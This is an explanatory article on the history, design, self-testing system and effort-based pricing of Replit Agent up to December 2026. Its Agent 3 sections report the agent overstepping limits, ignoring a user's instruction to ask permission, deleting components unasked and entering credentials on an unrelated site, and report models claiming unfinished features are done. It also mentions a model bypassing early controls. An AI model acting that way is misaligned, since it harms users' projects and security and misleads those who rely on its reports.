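# Replit Agent from its 2024 launch to Agent 3

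## What Replit Agent is and how the first two versions worked

Replit Agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and publishes a software application from a request in ordinary language. Amjad Masad, Faris Masad and Haya Odeh founded Replit, the American company that makes it, in 2016. The company's original product let people write and run programs in a web browser without installing anything. Replit hopes to sell the agent mostly to people who do not program. It launched the agent on 5 September 2024, released a rebuilt second version in February 2025 and followed it with Agent 3 in September 2025.

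Replit Agent is built around a language model, an AI model that takes in text and produces text in reply, in this case plans and code. Replit buys its models from AI laboratories, mainly Anthropic. A model can quickly write the code for a booking page, but someone still has to put the code into files, install the packages it depends on (ready-made code by other people), create a database for the bookings, start the program, work out what's wrong if it doesn't start, and put the result on a server that customers can reach. These are routine chores for a programmer, but they usually stop a hair salon owner from finishing the project.

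Replit already had most of the tools for those chores. Masad cited seven years of work on virtual machines, databases, file storage and a publishing system in *The Perfect Substrate for AGI, with Replit CEO Amjad Masad*, a spring 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He contrasted this with rival products that turn a design into a user interface and connect it to another company's database. The agent uses the tools Replit built for human developers, so it can do roughly what a person can do in a Replit workspace.

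### One request in the September 2024 version

Suppose the salon owner wanted a page where customers could book a haircut. *Exploring the Replit Agent*, a news item that reproduces Replit's instructions from the time, describes the process. The owner would log in and type a description of the page. Replit advised users to write it as if briefing a teammate and to let the agent choose the programming language. The agent would reply with a plan, a list of steps that the owner could edit or delete, for example to remove text-message reminders.

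Then the agent wrote the code, installed the packages and set up the database, showing a short message on the screen for each action. The result would probably have resembled what early users got. One of them, Martin Bowling, had a live site in under ten minutes, according to The Decoder's *First users praise Replit's new AI coding assistant*. It ran on Flask (a small framework for websites in the Python language), a Postgres database and plain JavaScript. If the booking page needed an outside service, the agent asked the owner for an API key, the password that lets one program use another.

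The owner could watch the agent build the app, try it, and report problems, such as a calendar that accepted bookings on Sundays. The agent changed the code and the owner tried again. When the app seemed right, the owner could publish it with a few clicks.

Another early user in The Decoder's report, Ansh Nanda, found that the agent could not handle user login or produce code for React, a library behind many interactive websites. This made it a poor choice for a first project such as a booking page where customers sign in to see past appointments. But Ethan Mollick, an AI researcher who did not know Python, used it to build an app that rates the mood of each paragraph in a text, which took 23 minutes and eight messages to the agent. These accounts come from enthusiasts who posted what had worked, and no one tracked how often the agent failed.

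Replit launched the agent in "early access", open only to subscribers on the paid Core and Teams plans, at no extra charge but with usage limits. Plushcap's *September 2024 Summaries* (2024), a digest of company blogs, records Replit's advice to treat it as "alpha" software, meaning an early test version. LangChain, whose tools Replit used, says in *Transforming how users build software from scratch, to code, to application* that only about 15 developers and influencers tried the agent in its alpha phase before launch. ZenML's *Building a Production-Ready Multi-Agent Coding Assistant*, drawing on a talk by Replit's president, Michele Catasta, reports that the decision to launch was based on what the team called "vibes". The team had used the product heavily in-house and had found that SWE-bench, a standard test of coding ability, could not measure the whole experience.

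Replit (2026) described the September 2024 release as "the first generally available coding agent" that let anyone build software by describing it. That is generous, because Replit didn't open the agent to free accounts until early February 2025.

### The loop and the division of work

Behind the chat window, Replit Agent ran an agent loop, in which the model chooses an action, an ordinary program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. Replit began with the simplest form, ReAct (short for reasoning and acting), in which the model is prompted to write down its reasoning before each action. For the booking page, the model might reason that appointments need a database table and issue the command to create one. If the command fails because no database exists yet, the error goes back to the model, which creates the database on the next turn.

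Tool calls were the agent's weak point. Replit gave it more than 30 tools, many of which needed several settings. Model makers already offered a standard method, function calling, in which the model fills in a structured form for each tool, but Replit's engineers found it unreliable, so they had the model write each call as a line of code in a cut-down version of Python. Replit's servers checked the line against the tool's rules and had the model try again if it broke them. According to ZenML, about 90% of calls were valid, which means they had the correct form but were not necessarily the right action.

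A single agent with all the tools also made too many mistakes, so Replit split the work among subagents, which are separate runs of a model that each get one limited task and report back. In the 2024 version, a manager oversaw the workflow, editors changed the code, and a verifier checked it. Each saw only the tools and instructions its job required, on the theory that every extra option is another chance to choose badly. Replit kept this approach after that version. Replit (2026) promises that Missions, a product of November 2026, will coordinate a "swarm of agents".

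Replit connected the agent's parts with LangGraph, a framework from LangChain that lets engineers lay out an agent as a graph. Each node is a kind of work, and the connections determine what can follow what. LangChain's accounts of the project also advertise its tools, but they agree with Catasta's talk on the design. The main model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Editing files was difficult, and Replit had tried fine-tuning a model for it, which means training the model further on one's own examples. That produced no breakthrough, but file editing improved when Replit switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Smaller models did side jobs such as summarising.

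The summaries mattered because a long session overflows the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at one time. Replit cut material that no longer seemed relevant and shortened completed steps to brief descriptions.

A worse problem in long sessions was that errors compound. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and nothing repairs the failures, a 50-step run succeeds only about 36% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but Replit did see reliability fall quickly after around 50 steps. Sessions could be long. LangChain's *Pushing LangSmith to new limits with Replit Agent's complex workflows in LangGraph* describes logs of single runs with hundreds of entries, counting every model call and tool result.

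Replit addressed this in several ways. When a tool failed, the error message went back to the model for another try. Every five steps, the agent paused while the model checked whether it had made any progress. If it hadn't, the agent could return to an earlier state and try a different approach. Replit also saved the state of the project as a checkpoint at every major step, and users could click a button to return to an earlier checkpoint, which is called a rollback. A salon owner whose calendar broke after the fifth change could go back to the fourth without knowing what had gone wrong. Replit later billed by the checkpoint as well.

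The verifier could take screenshots and run automatic checks on the code, but it often fell back on asking the user, through a tool built for that purpose. This was deliberate, because the company wanted users to stay involved. "We don't strive for full autonomy," Catasta told LangChain. A person who looks at the app every few minutes does interrupt the build-up of errors. But Catasta (2025), in *The 3 Pillars of Autonomy*, a conference talk given after the release of Agent 3, acknowledged that the first version had depended on users to test by hand, and that they did not want to spend their time on it. People who don't program also couldn't tell the agent much about a fault except that something looked broken.

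### Agent v2

Replit released Agent v2 on 25 February 2025, again in early access. The company's changelog entry *February 28, 2025* (2025) names Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the new model and tells users to join the "Explorer Program" to try it. Only paying customers could do so at that stage. The entry for the general release, *March 28, 2025* (2025), announces that v2 is available to all users.

Ben's Bites' *What's new with Replit Agent v2* reports that Replit described v2 as a ground-up rebuild, not just a change of model, and what Masad and Catasta later told interviewers supports this. The clearest difference was in how the agent gathered context before an edit. In the first version, Replit's own software did much of the work of selecting the relevant parts of a project and putting them in the prompt. In v2, the model started with less material and searched for the rest itself. For example,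 if a booking page gave two customers the same slot, the v2 agent would first form a hypothesis, perhaps that the page checks for free slots before it saves a booking, which lets two people book the same slot at once. It would then find and read the files that handle saving before changing anything.

In *Replit Agent v2 Now Available*, a thread on Replit's user forum, one early poster complained that the first agent would "butcher" an entire code base whenever they asked for a change in how the app handled files. One complaint is weak evidence, but it describes the fault that searching before editing should reduce.

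Replit also removed some of the constraints on the model, which Masad called rails. The 2024 version was quick to treat the model as stuck in a loop and intervene. V2 gave the model more freedom, added a reasoning step to keep it on course, and ran several times as long. Masad still favoured a graph in which the agent moves from searching to editing, running the program, observing the result, and back to searching, but he thought four to six nodes were enough and a hundred far too many. He wanted ordinary programs to handle any step they could do without the model. The graph also lets Replit restart the agent at the right point when its machine crashes.

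The most visible new feature for users was the live design preview, which showed the interface while the agent was still building it. Replit compared it to time-lapse photography, according to Plushcap. The salon owner could see the calendar and object to it before the rest of the app existed.

Catasta's 2025 talk sorts coding agents into three generations and matches them to Replit's releases. The earliest agents got their autonomy from prompting alone, through ReAct. Model makers then put a lot of effort into tool calling, and Replit built its next version on models that could do it natively. Agent 3 belongs to the third generation, which can work coherently for an hour or more. The scheme slightly oversimplifies the history, since the 2024 agent already had subagents and its own Python dialect for tool calls, but it captures what changed between the first two versions. In 2024 Replit's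 engineers had to work around the models' weakness at tool calling. By early 2025 the models had improved enough that the engineers could remove some of those workarounds.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet suited this looser arrangement better than it suited Assistant, a simpler Replit tool that answered one request at a time. Masad told Nathan Labenz of The Cognitive Revolution that the model "was really hard to make work for Assistant" because Anthropic had trained it to work with more freedom. He thought many engineers disliked it because "it wants to be the engineer" and leaves them no decisions. Replit's February changelog had announced Claude 3.7 for an "Advanced" mode of Assistant, but in the later interview Masad said Assistant ran on 3.5. Perhaps only the optional mode got the newer model, or perhaps Replit withdrew it.

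Masad saw the trait as an advantage for Replit, whose customers need less control than professionals do. But those customers were also the least able to check the decisions the model tended to make for them. By Labenz's account, Claude 3.7 had already bypassed some of Replit's early controls on the agent.

Users could not choose the model either. In *Building Replit Agent v2* (2025), the transcript of an on-stage conversation from about May of that year, Catasta explained that Replit tuned its prompts so closely to one main model that supporting three would mean maintaining three sets of prompts. Having a single main model made it simple to switch all users to a new one at once, and on 23 May 2025 Replit (2025) announced that the agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's successor to 3.7. By July 2026, Replit (2026) was letting users pick the agent's primary model.

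By then Replit hid the file list by default, and Catasta said that, by the company's internal count, the share of users who still edited code by hand had fallen from about one in four to one in ten. He hoped it would reach zero. Catasta said Replit still relied "solely on humans" for testing, even though much of what the agent asked people to check was "fairly trivial", such as typing data into a form and clicking around a simple interface.

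## How Agent 3 works for longer and tests its own output

According to TestingCatalog's *ICYMI Replit launches Agent 3 for autonomous workflows and testing*, Masad announced Agent 3 on 10 September 2025. That was about four months after Catasta said the company relied on people for all its testing. Replit's changelog from that week lists three main changes: the agent could test an app in a real browser and repair what it found, work for up to 200 minutes without user input, and build other agents and automations. Longer runs would have made little sense without the testing, because uncaught errors compound.

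### Screens with nothing behind them

Replit built the testing mainly to catch Potemkin interfaces, screens that look finished but have nothing working behind them. In the salon owner's app, this might be a "Book now" button with no code attached, or a list of tomorrow's appointments filled with invented customers. The term comes from *Enabling Agent 3 to Self-Test at Scale with REPL-Based Verification*, a December 2025 post about the testing system by Replit engineers Zhong, Zhao and Carelli.

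Catasta calls the same thing a "painted door" and says it also occurs in parts of an app that users never see. He partly blames the models, which can leave a task unfinished and then report that it is done. A salon owner who sees a tidy calendar has no reason to doubt that report until a customer arrives for an appointment the app never recorded.

Catasta said that in Replit's internal evaluations, more than 30% of individual features were broken when the agent first connected them, and almost every app had at least one broken feature. He gave no sample size and did not explain how Replit chose the apps or decided what counted as broken, so the 30% is hard to interpret. The two claims are consistent, though. If each feature independently had a 30% chance of being broken, only about 3% of apps with ten features would have no broken features.

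Later tests with published methods also found many faults in first builds. *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on building and extending web apps based on real Replit projects. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, got everything right on the first try in 46% of cases. Models have improved quickly since. Vaezipoor's *Vibe Check* reports that by May 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.8% of the tasks that involved building an app from scratch. Both sources have a stake in Replit, since many of the ViBench researchers work there and Vaezipoor works for Georgian, one of its investors. The testing company Vals AI has no such tie, and in its *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) the leading model in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, still failed about one test in six.

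### Ways to check an app

Catasta orders the available checks roughly by how much of the app they exercise. The simplest is static analysis, in which a program reads the code without running it. This catches a misspelt name but can miss a button that does nothing, because the button's code may still be valid. Running the app reveals crashes, but only in the parts that run.

Automated tests of the app's parts come next. A unit test checks one piece in isolation, such as the function that finds free slots, and it passes even if the booking page never uses that function. An API test sends requests directly to the app's server, so it can confirm that the server stores a booking, but not that clicking "Book now" sends the request.

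A tester has to click a button to find out whether it works. Browser tools let a model do this through the document object model (DOM), the browser's internal outline of the page. The model picks from a list of actions, such as opening a tab, clicking or filling in a field. Catasta objects that no list covers everything people do on web pages. For instance, a salon's calendar might let staff drag an appointment from Tuesday to Thursday, which the list might not include.

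Computer use comes closest to what a customer experiences. The model looks at screenshots and operates the mouse and keyboard, so it can in principle do whatever a person can. But this is slow and expensive, because the model needs a new screenshot to see what each action did.

Replit combines these methods. Its testing agent mostly uses code to query the database, read logs, call the API and click on the page, and it falls back on screenshots when nothing else works. Replit also has the main agent build apps in a form that suits this kind of testing. That may be why the feature works only with web apps written entirely in JavaScript or made with Streamlit, a Python framework, according to Replit's user guide, *App Testing*.

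### A test from start to finish

The main agent decides when to run App Testing based on how much has changed, so tests do not run after every request.

Suppose Agent 3 has just finished a booking page. It writes a test plan, perhaps to book a haircut for Saturday at ten, check that the slot disappears, cancel the booking and check that the slot comes back. It gives this plan to a subagent, which carries it out by writing short programs with Playwright, a library for controlling a browser from code.

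The subagent runs these programs in a notebook, which executes code one piece at a time and stores the results. Programmers call this kind of environment a REPL, for "read-eval-print loop". One piece of code might log in as a customer, fill in the form and click "Book now". The browser stays open and the variables keep their values, so the next piece can start with the customer still logged in and the booking number available.

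The subagent reads a stripped-down version of the page's structure to see what happened. It can also check the app's logs and database, so it can detect a Potemkin interface, such as a page that shows a booking as confirmed while the bookings table stays empty.

When the subagent has worked through the plan, it returns a summary to the main agent, which fixes the faults. During the test, the salon owner can watch a cursor move around the app in a preview window, and can replay the session as a video afterwards. If the agent gets stuck, most often at a login to an outside account such as Gmail, the owner can press a button to take over briefly. If the owner doesn't respond within ten minutes, the agent carries on as if they had chosen to skip, and ends the test if it can't continue without help.

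Zhong, Zhao and Carelli illustrate the benefit of writing code with a test that has to move a calendar forward by 36 months. With a list of browser tools, the model would need a separate call for each click of the arrow, 36 in all, and would receive the new page after each one. In the notebook, it writes a loop that clicks the arrow 36 times, which takes a single call.

They also estimate that filling in a form with five fields by computer use costs about $0.50 and takes 30 to 90 seconds. An App Testing session has a median cost of $0.20. These figures don't give an exact ratio, because the first is an estimate for one small task and the second is a median for sessions of varying length. For App Testing to be ten times cheaper, the typical session would have to cost $2 by computer use, as much as filling in four such forms, which seems plausible for a test of a working app.

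Replit's launch post, *Introducing Agent 3*, described Agent 3's testing system as 3 times faster and 10 times more cost-effective than computer use models. In his talk about two months later, Catasta said it was roughly ten times better on both speed and cost. Neither statement included the conditions of the comparison, so nobody outside Replit can tell whether the system had become faster or Catasta was rounding up. He also told the audience that testing was "still very slow" despite Replit's efforts, and that he wanted a future version to test while the coding continued.

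The agent can also keep the code, which is another advantage over a series of clicks. If the salon owner later asks for gift vouchers, the agent can rerun the old booking test to find out whether the new feature broke anything.

### How much the testing helps

The best independent evidence that self-testing helps comes from a study of models outside Replit. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the test that Vals AI now runs, gave 16 models up to five hours to build each of 50 web apps, with a browser available throughout. Models that used the browser more while building generally produced apps that passed more tests, with a correlation of 0.72. Controlling for how long each model worked did not change the correlation. The number of code edits had almost no relation to success.

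GPT-5.2 used the browser about 26 times per app and passed 53.5% of the tests, while the related GPT-5.2-Codex used it about 9 times and passed 37.9%. The correlation between browser use and pass rate across the 16 models doesn't establish that testing improves results, because more capable models may also check their work more often. An experiment that switched testing on and off for the same model would give better evidence.

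Self-testing is also poorly suited to catching missing features. Tran and colleagues found that, among apps that started successfully, 46.7% of failures came from features the model had never built. In Replit's system the main agent writes the test plan, so if it leaves out a way for customers to cancel, it may well leave cancellation out of the tests too. Replit's user guide advises users whose tests leave gaps to name the important steps the agent should check, which partly solves the problem but returns a little of the testing work to them.

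The browser method can be very accurate if the plan is good. Replit later used a similar system to grade apps for ViBench, and ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026) traces that system to Replit's research on self-testing. People wrote the ViBench test plans, and the automatic grader agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 steps. But accuracy depends heavily on the model. When Tran and colleagues compared several models as graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with human reviewers on 86% of steps and GPT-5.2 on 36%.

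Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues also give a reason to test early. Seven of the nine models they tested did worse when adding features to their own apps than to a sound reference version, because errors left in the first build made the second harder.

None of this measures Agent 3 directly. The closest measure is AfterQuery's *App-Bench*, which tested ten coding tools on six demanding apps in December 2025, when Agent 3 was Replit's current version. Each tool received one description and no further help, and two developers checked the results by hand. Counting the best of three attempts at each app, Replit delivered 35.1% of the required features, while the leading tool, Orchids, delivered 76.8%. The tools often left placeholders where key features should have been. The apps were much harder than a booking page (one was a hospital dashboard with live bed counts and several kinds of user),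 and the test covered only first builds on default settings. Still, a score of 35% is hard to reconcile with the idea that App Testing had largely solved the problem of unfinished features.

### Keeping a long run coherent

Testing produces a lot of text, such as page structures, log entries and error messages. According to Zhong, Zhao and Carelli, the main agent's context window often already holds 80,000 to 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by the time a test begins. If the main agent did the testing itself, every click would add more text, and the model would have to process the entire context each time it chose what to do next.

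Catasta said that Replit began working on automated testing before its subagents were very advanced, and that combining code changes and browser actions in the main loop confused it. Replit therefore moved testing to a subagent with its own context window. When the subagent finishes, Replit sends its last observation to the main agent and discards the rest of the window. The main agent receives the finding that cancelled slots do not reappear, for example, without the forty steps that led to it.

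The 2024 version trimmed and summarised old material to handle long sessions. Agent 3 also keeps much of what it needs in files. It can save the plan and the remaining tasks, write documentation alongside the code, and leave itself notes to read when they become relevant. If the owner says at the start that the salon closes on Sundays, a note can preserve that rule after the original message has dropped out of the context window. The agent can also open the project's code to see what it has already built.

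Catasta said this approach let Replit complete most tasks, even ambitious ones, within 200,000 tokens. He saw no need to wait for models with context windows of ten million tokens or more. He also showed a chart from the live product in which "memories per compression" rose from about 35 to between 45 and 50 after Replit introduced a new system for managing subagents. Catasta did not define a memory, but he used the chart to show that the agent could do more before it had to condense its context again.

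### Building agents and automations

Agent 3 could also build software that uses a language model. At launch, Replit offered three kinds in beta: bots for the workplace chat service Slack, bots for the messaging app Telegram, and automations that run on a schedule. The salon owner could ask for a Telegram bot that takes bookings, or for an email every evening with the next day's appointments. New "connectors" let users sign in to a service such as Notion once and use it in several projects.

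For these projects, the agent writes code for Mastra, a framework for building agents in the TypeScript language. The company behind Mastra describes how Matt Palmer, head of developer relations, made a digest of the technology site Hacker News in three prompts. The agent wrote instructions for the model, made tools to fetch and extract the articles, and connected the steps into a workflow. Each user's automation runs in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with a separate database.

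Mastra adds that saving a workflow's progress, so that it survives a server failure, raised Replit's success rate from 80% to 96%. Mastra was advertising its product and did not define success. App Testing works only on web applications, so owners of such bots had less protection against unfinished work than owners of websites.

### Unrequested work and the four autonomy levels

Complaints began within days of the launch. In *Best way to work with agent 3*, a diary on Replit's forum, one user described switching off App Testing and the "Max autonomy" option. The user also told the agent to behave like Agent 2 and to ask permission before using any of its new abilities, including the "architect", another agent it could consult. On 14 September the user wrote that the agent had ignored the instruction and assigned work to the architect.

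Catasta responded in a forum post, *Replit is listening*, signed "Michele". He acknowledged that users found Agent 3 "too autonomous" and that it did more work than they wanted. App Testing had sometimes run too long and still had trouble with logins. He also conceded that Agent 3 had mishandled some projects made with the first two versions.

He denied that Replit had neglected compatibility with older projects. He said the new agent readily tried to fix technical debt, the shortcuts and flaws in code that make later changes harder, and could be overwhelmed by a project with too much of it. This is plausible, because an agent that inspects a whole project before changing a line of text will find more to fix in an untidy one, and each repair can affect other code. But earlier versions of Replit's agent had written much of that untidy code, and customers had no way of knowing it was there.

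Replit's remedy, announced nine days after the launch in its *September 19, 2025* (2025), was a setting with four autonomy levels. On Low, the agent only carries out the task list. Medium adds a review of the code, High adds a review of the whole app, and Max lets the agent do all the planning itself. Catasta recommended Low for people who wanted something close to Agent v2, Medium for projects begun with the older agents, and High for new projects, where the agent could catch problems before they spread.

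The replies to his post were mixed. One user ran the agent on High to audit a complete project from the v2 period, without changing any code, and was pleased with the result. Another asked it to install two tracking tools and fix a page that flashed when it reloaded, and received a plan with about 15 additional items. On Medium, the level Catasta recommended for older projects, the agent then deleted three components and built a redirect that the user had not asked for. The user rolled all of it back.

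Another report, apparently from the same person, describes a day of attempts to fix a flickering page. The flicker remained, the page's loading time rose from 1.3 seconds to at least 18, and the agent removed a photo gallery. During a browser check on High, it went to an unrelated website and tried to log in with a username and password. Entering a password on the wrong site is a more serious risk than wasted work. These are individual accounts from a forum where unhappy customers are more likely to post, so they don't show how common the failures were.

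Customers were also badly equipped to choose a setting. Catasta described the choice as a trade-off between cost and technical debt, and a salon owner can judge only the cost. Someone who chose Low to stop the agent from making unwanted changes also gave up the reviews that might have found a button that didn't work.

One user later wrote in the same thread that Agent 3 had "earned my trust back", though by then they were using ChatGPT to draft and check every request before giving it to Replit. Replit has since rearranged the controls. Its later documentation lists Free, Power and Max modes with an effort slider, and the App Testing guide places the feature under "Advanced settings", where users can turn it on in some modes, though it stays off in Lite mode.

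## How the agent is priced and why users complained

Replit charges for the agent's work even when the customer didn't ask for it, so many of the customers who complained about unrequested work in September 2025 also complained about the bill.

### Why a flat fee fits an agent badly

A conventional software company can charge everyone the same monthly fee because an extra hour of use costs it almost nothing. But Replit pays for a model call at every step the agent takes. Sacra's *Finance & ops at Replit on AI-powered development platforms* puts Replit's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, at 23%. Pure software companies can reach 70% to 90%.

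The Information's *Replit's Margins Illustrate the High Costs of Coding Agents* reports that the margin was also unstable, ranging from negative 14% to 36% during 2025, while annualized revenue climbed from $2 million in August 2024 to $144 million in July 2025. At negative 14%, Replit was spending $1.14 to serve its customers for every dollar they paid. Replit couldn't count on cheaper models to improve the margin. Prices for the best ones had hardly fallen in a year, according to The Information's *Why Replit is Betting AI Prices Will Never Come Down*, and products like Replit's were using more processing to get better results.

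Replit launched the agent in 2024 for a flat fee with usage limits, and later charged $0.25 for each checkpoint. Under a flat fee, someone who makes two small edits a year pays the same as someone who builds three apps a day, so Replit either loses money on heavy users or has to limit everyone.

The flat price of $0.25 per checkpoint was easy to understand but measured work badly. Replit told customers in a June 2025 email, which zahirbmirza (2025) reposted on Hacker News as *Replit just changed their Pricing*, that a small edit cost $0.25 and a large task could trigger several $0.25 charges. Changing the colour of a "Book now" button cost as much as a checkpoint containing a whole cancellation page. A request for gift vouchers cost $1.50 if it produced six checkpoints, and the user couldn't know the number beforehand. Replit explained that it had designed the price for an early agent that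 mostly did short, simple jobs of similar length.

### Pricing by effort

Replit replaced its earlier pricing with effort-based pricing, which charges for each request according to the time and computation it used. A request now produces at most one checkpoint. Simple requests cost as little as $0.06 and involved ones could cost several dollars, according to a summary of Replit's July 2025 post *Effort-Based Pricing Recap*. The change took effect on 18 June for new users and on 2 July for existing users.

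The change also affected rollbacks, because a checkpoint is a saved state as well as a billing unit. Replit's *July 4, 2025* (2025) presents the single checkpoint per run as an improvement, and it does shorten the bill. But if the agent adds vouchers correctly and then breaks the calendar during the same request, the owner has no saved state between the two changes.

Replit introduced two optional settings at the same time. "High power model" switched to a more capable model, and "extended thinking" had the agent reason for longer.

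The price of a request depends on its size and on how much text the model has to read. The model needs the relevant code and the earlier conversation before it can change anything, so the same edit costs more in a large project or at the end of a long chat. GUVI, a training company, calls context size the "hidden driver of costs". A salon owner who types a one-line request has no reason to think about all that text.

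The rollout of the new pricing went badly. For a little over six hours on 11 July, an error in Replit's cost calculation caused charges that were often much too high. Replit said the error affected about 6% of paying users. The company promised to refund the full cost of the affected checkpoints and gave $10 in credit to everyone who had used the new pricing. It also admitted that the wider transition had fallen short of its standards.

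The credit did not satisfy everyone. In *Why I Won't Pay to Train Your Model*, Schürmann announced that he had cancelled his subscription and would not return for $10. He objected that paying customers had become unpaid testers. He had a point about testing, since Replit still relied on people to do it.

### What individual jobs cost

Early in the new scheme, a user posted the figures for a job in which the agent repaired something it had broken. The job took eight minutes of work and 23 actions, and cost $1.04, or $7.80 an hour. The user expected much higher bills and called the scheme "a bit cash-grabby" in *Really not a fan of "effort based pricing"*, a thread on Replit's forum. Another user replied that eight minutes of coding would previously have produced four or five checkpoints. Those would have cost $1.00 to $1.25, so the new price was at the low end of the old range.

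Agent 3 was more expensive, according to the user who had asked for two tracking tools and got a plan with some 15 extra items. In a reply to Catasta's forum post, the user listed charges of $0.50 for the plan, $0.33 for a shorter version of it, and $2.11 for five minutes of building. The total was $2.94 for about seven minutes, or $25 an hour. The user remembered paying $6 to $8 an hour with v2.

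Catasta had told customers to expect to pay about $10 an hour while the agent ran autonomously, though the cost would vary a lot and be higher with the high-power model. At that rate, the seven minutes would have cost $1.17. A few minutes is a poor basis for an hourly rate, but another user replied that both an old project and a new app had cost more than $10 an hour. Even the customer who was pleased with the agent's audit of a v2 project had paid "a few dollars" for about eight minutes, which would have cost $1.33 at Catasta's rate. Long runs may cost less per hour because they include more time waiting for installations and tests, whereas a short job consists mostly of the model reading the project.

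The day of failed attempts to fix a flickering page cost $10.22 for about 171 actions, or 6 cents each. The eight-minute job from the earlier thread cost 4.5 cents per action. Two jobs are too few to show whether Replit's prices rose, but the rates differ far less than the bills do. Most of the difference between the bills came from the number of actions, and the actions on the flickering page achieved nothing.

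A full 200-minute run would cost about $33 at Catasta's rate and $83 at $25 an hour. The customer who liked the audit still ruled out the Max autonomy level, which allowed such runs, because they would not be able to control or see the cost.

### What users objected to

Most of the complaints come from Replit's own forum. The charges users reported are probably accurate, since some users pasted them from the agent's summary of the job. But outsiders can't see the project, the length of the chat or the full request, and people with ordinary bills rarely post them. The threads show that customers paid these sums for this kind of work, but they can't be used to work out the average bill or the share of customers who got poor value.

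Users often complained that charges were unpredictable. In the sarcastically titled *"Effort Based Pricing" seems real fair*, a user described paying $8.78 for 135 actions that built a set of automated email campaigns, then $2 for 15 actions on a button. At the first job's rate, the button should have cost about $0.97. The user suspected that Replit was catching up on money it had missed. More likely, actions vary in cost, and later ones in a long conversation require the model to read more text. But customers can't reproduce the bill from the numbers on the screen, which makes such suspicions more likely.

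Charges grew with Agent 3. In *Agent 3 is extremely expensive*, one customer reported spending more than $300 in a day on three apps. A user in *Agent 3 Cost* objected that Replit hid the running total during a chat, and that a run could go wrong after five minutes and continue for 200 minutes. Another user said they had made no progress for four days because they could no longer plan their spending. They wrote that customers of their previous employer got nearly a year's notice of price changes.

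Paying for the agent's own mistakes caused more resentment. A contributor to *Thoughts on Agent 3, Replit's Pricing, and Target Audience* spent over $200 in a week on five changes, which took nine hours to fix, and blamed the agents for most of the trouble. The contributor spent $50 in one day getting a form to save its contents to the database, apparently because the form looked finished but didn't work. A user in *Agent 3 Experience & Feedback* asked for a discount when users have to repeat the same request to the agent.

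Under effort-based pricing, customers pay for the agent's failed attempts, even though Replit chooses the model and designs the agent. A job that takes five attempts brings in more revenue than one that takes a single attempt, so the pricing doesn't reward Replit for getting things right the first time, although it has other reasons to want the agent to succeed, since unhappy customers leave. Replit can reasonably argue that it pays for the model whether or not a repair works, and that a poorly worded request can also cause a failure. A fixed price for a working feature would shift the risk of failure to Replit.

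Users also complained about charges for planning and for trivial replies. One customer paid $0.12 for a message in which the agent asked them to switch from planning to building. *Agent 3 Cost* reports a $0.15 charge for correcting the agent and notes that model makers charge only a tiny fraction of that per token. But a short reply can require the model to read many tokens. At an illustrative $3 per million tokens, reading 50,000 tokens of code and conversation costs $0.15. The paper's proposed remedy is still sound, which is to have a small, cheap model answer simple questions and pass only the hard work to the full agent.

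Owners of existing projects also complained about the price of small changes. A user of Agent 3 asked for a wider address box on mobile screens and paid $0.77 for a change they thought would have cost about $0.20 before. The box came out wider than they wanted. Agent 3's tendency to repair older code may have added to the price, on top of the cost of reading a large project. The user was willing to pay for automatic testing and repairs but couldn't tell whether such a simple change had involved any.

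Cursor and Claude Code, two tools for professional programmers, also faced a backlash in August over pricing changes, according to LeadDev's *The great AI coding assistant bait and switch* (2025).

### Replit's answer, and the users who agreed with it

In his September post, Catasta denied that Replit had raised its prices. He said Agent 3 often ran longer, which made each message more expensive, but also found and fixed more faults, so customers would "often end up spending less" for the same functionality. He promised updates on spending while the agent worked through its task list, and said Replit was considering a running meter.

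The first part is compatible with most of the complaints, because bills still rise when the agent uses more computation at the same price. The claim about savings is harder to assess because Catasta didn't give the cost of a working feature, including later repairs, under v2 and under Agent 3. He may have been right about new projects, where he said customers were having a better experience, but the customers who rolled back everything didn't save money.

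Some users defended Replit's pricing. One contributor to *Agent 3 Cost* argued that Replit was entitled to a profit, and that its agent offered more than direct access to a model because it understood the customer's app. The contributor considered a charge of $0.15 for 11 seconds of work fairly transparent. They thought the real problem was that the agent did work without consent and showed the cost only at the end. They also predicted that cheaper rivals would raise prices once their investors' money ran out.

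One participant in the summer thread changed their mind after a full billing cycle, writing that costs had not risen much and that they now left extended thinking on almost all the time. Fewer users liked the high-power model, and one user had paid $32 for an attempt that failed.

The user who had begun checking every request with ChatGPT also found the cost per prompt reasonable again. This suggests that clear instructions save money, but a salon owner shouldn't need ChatGPT to keep Replit Agent's costs down.

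### The terms in December 2026

Replit still uses effort-based pricing for paid work, but customers can now start with Free Mode, which it introduced in August 2026. Free Mode runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model. An 80% cut in Luna's price made this possible, according to *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* (Forlini, 2026). The name is a little misleading, since new customers need a subscription to the Core plan at $20 a month or the Pro plan at $100. Replit closed its free Starter plan to new customers in November 2026 and offers eligible ones a three-day trial of Core instead. On both paid plans, the Free Mode allowance resets every five hours and also has a weekly limit.

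The two paid modes are Power and Max. Replit's *Free Agent Mode* explains that the old Economy mode is now Power and the old Power mode is now Max, so anyone following advice from early 2026 could easily choose the wrong one. In either mode, customers can let Replit pick a model for each task, a feature it announced in *Intelligent Model Routing* (2026). Together with Free Mode, this comes close to what *Agent 3 Cost* had asked for almost a year earlier.

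If a request needs more than Free Mode offers, the agent has to ask before it starts paid work. Approval covers only that request, and the customer then returns to Free Mode. This addresses the charges for trivial replies, at least until the allowance runs out. It helps less with unpredictable bills, because customers can approve paid work without knowing what it will cost.

Replit bills planning in Power and Max like any other request, even when no code changes. In Free Mode, planning counts against the allowance. Replit's *Managing spend* nevertheless recommends planning as a way to save money, on the grounds that it uses fewer tokens than writing code. Planning can save money, for example if a $0.50 plan prevents a $2 mistake, but the customer who paid for a plan full of unwanted items didn't benefit.

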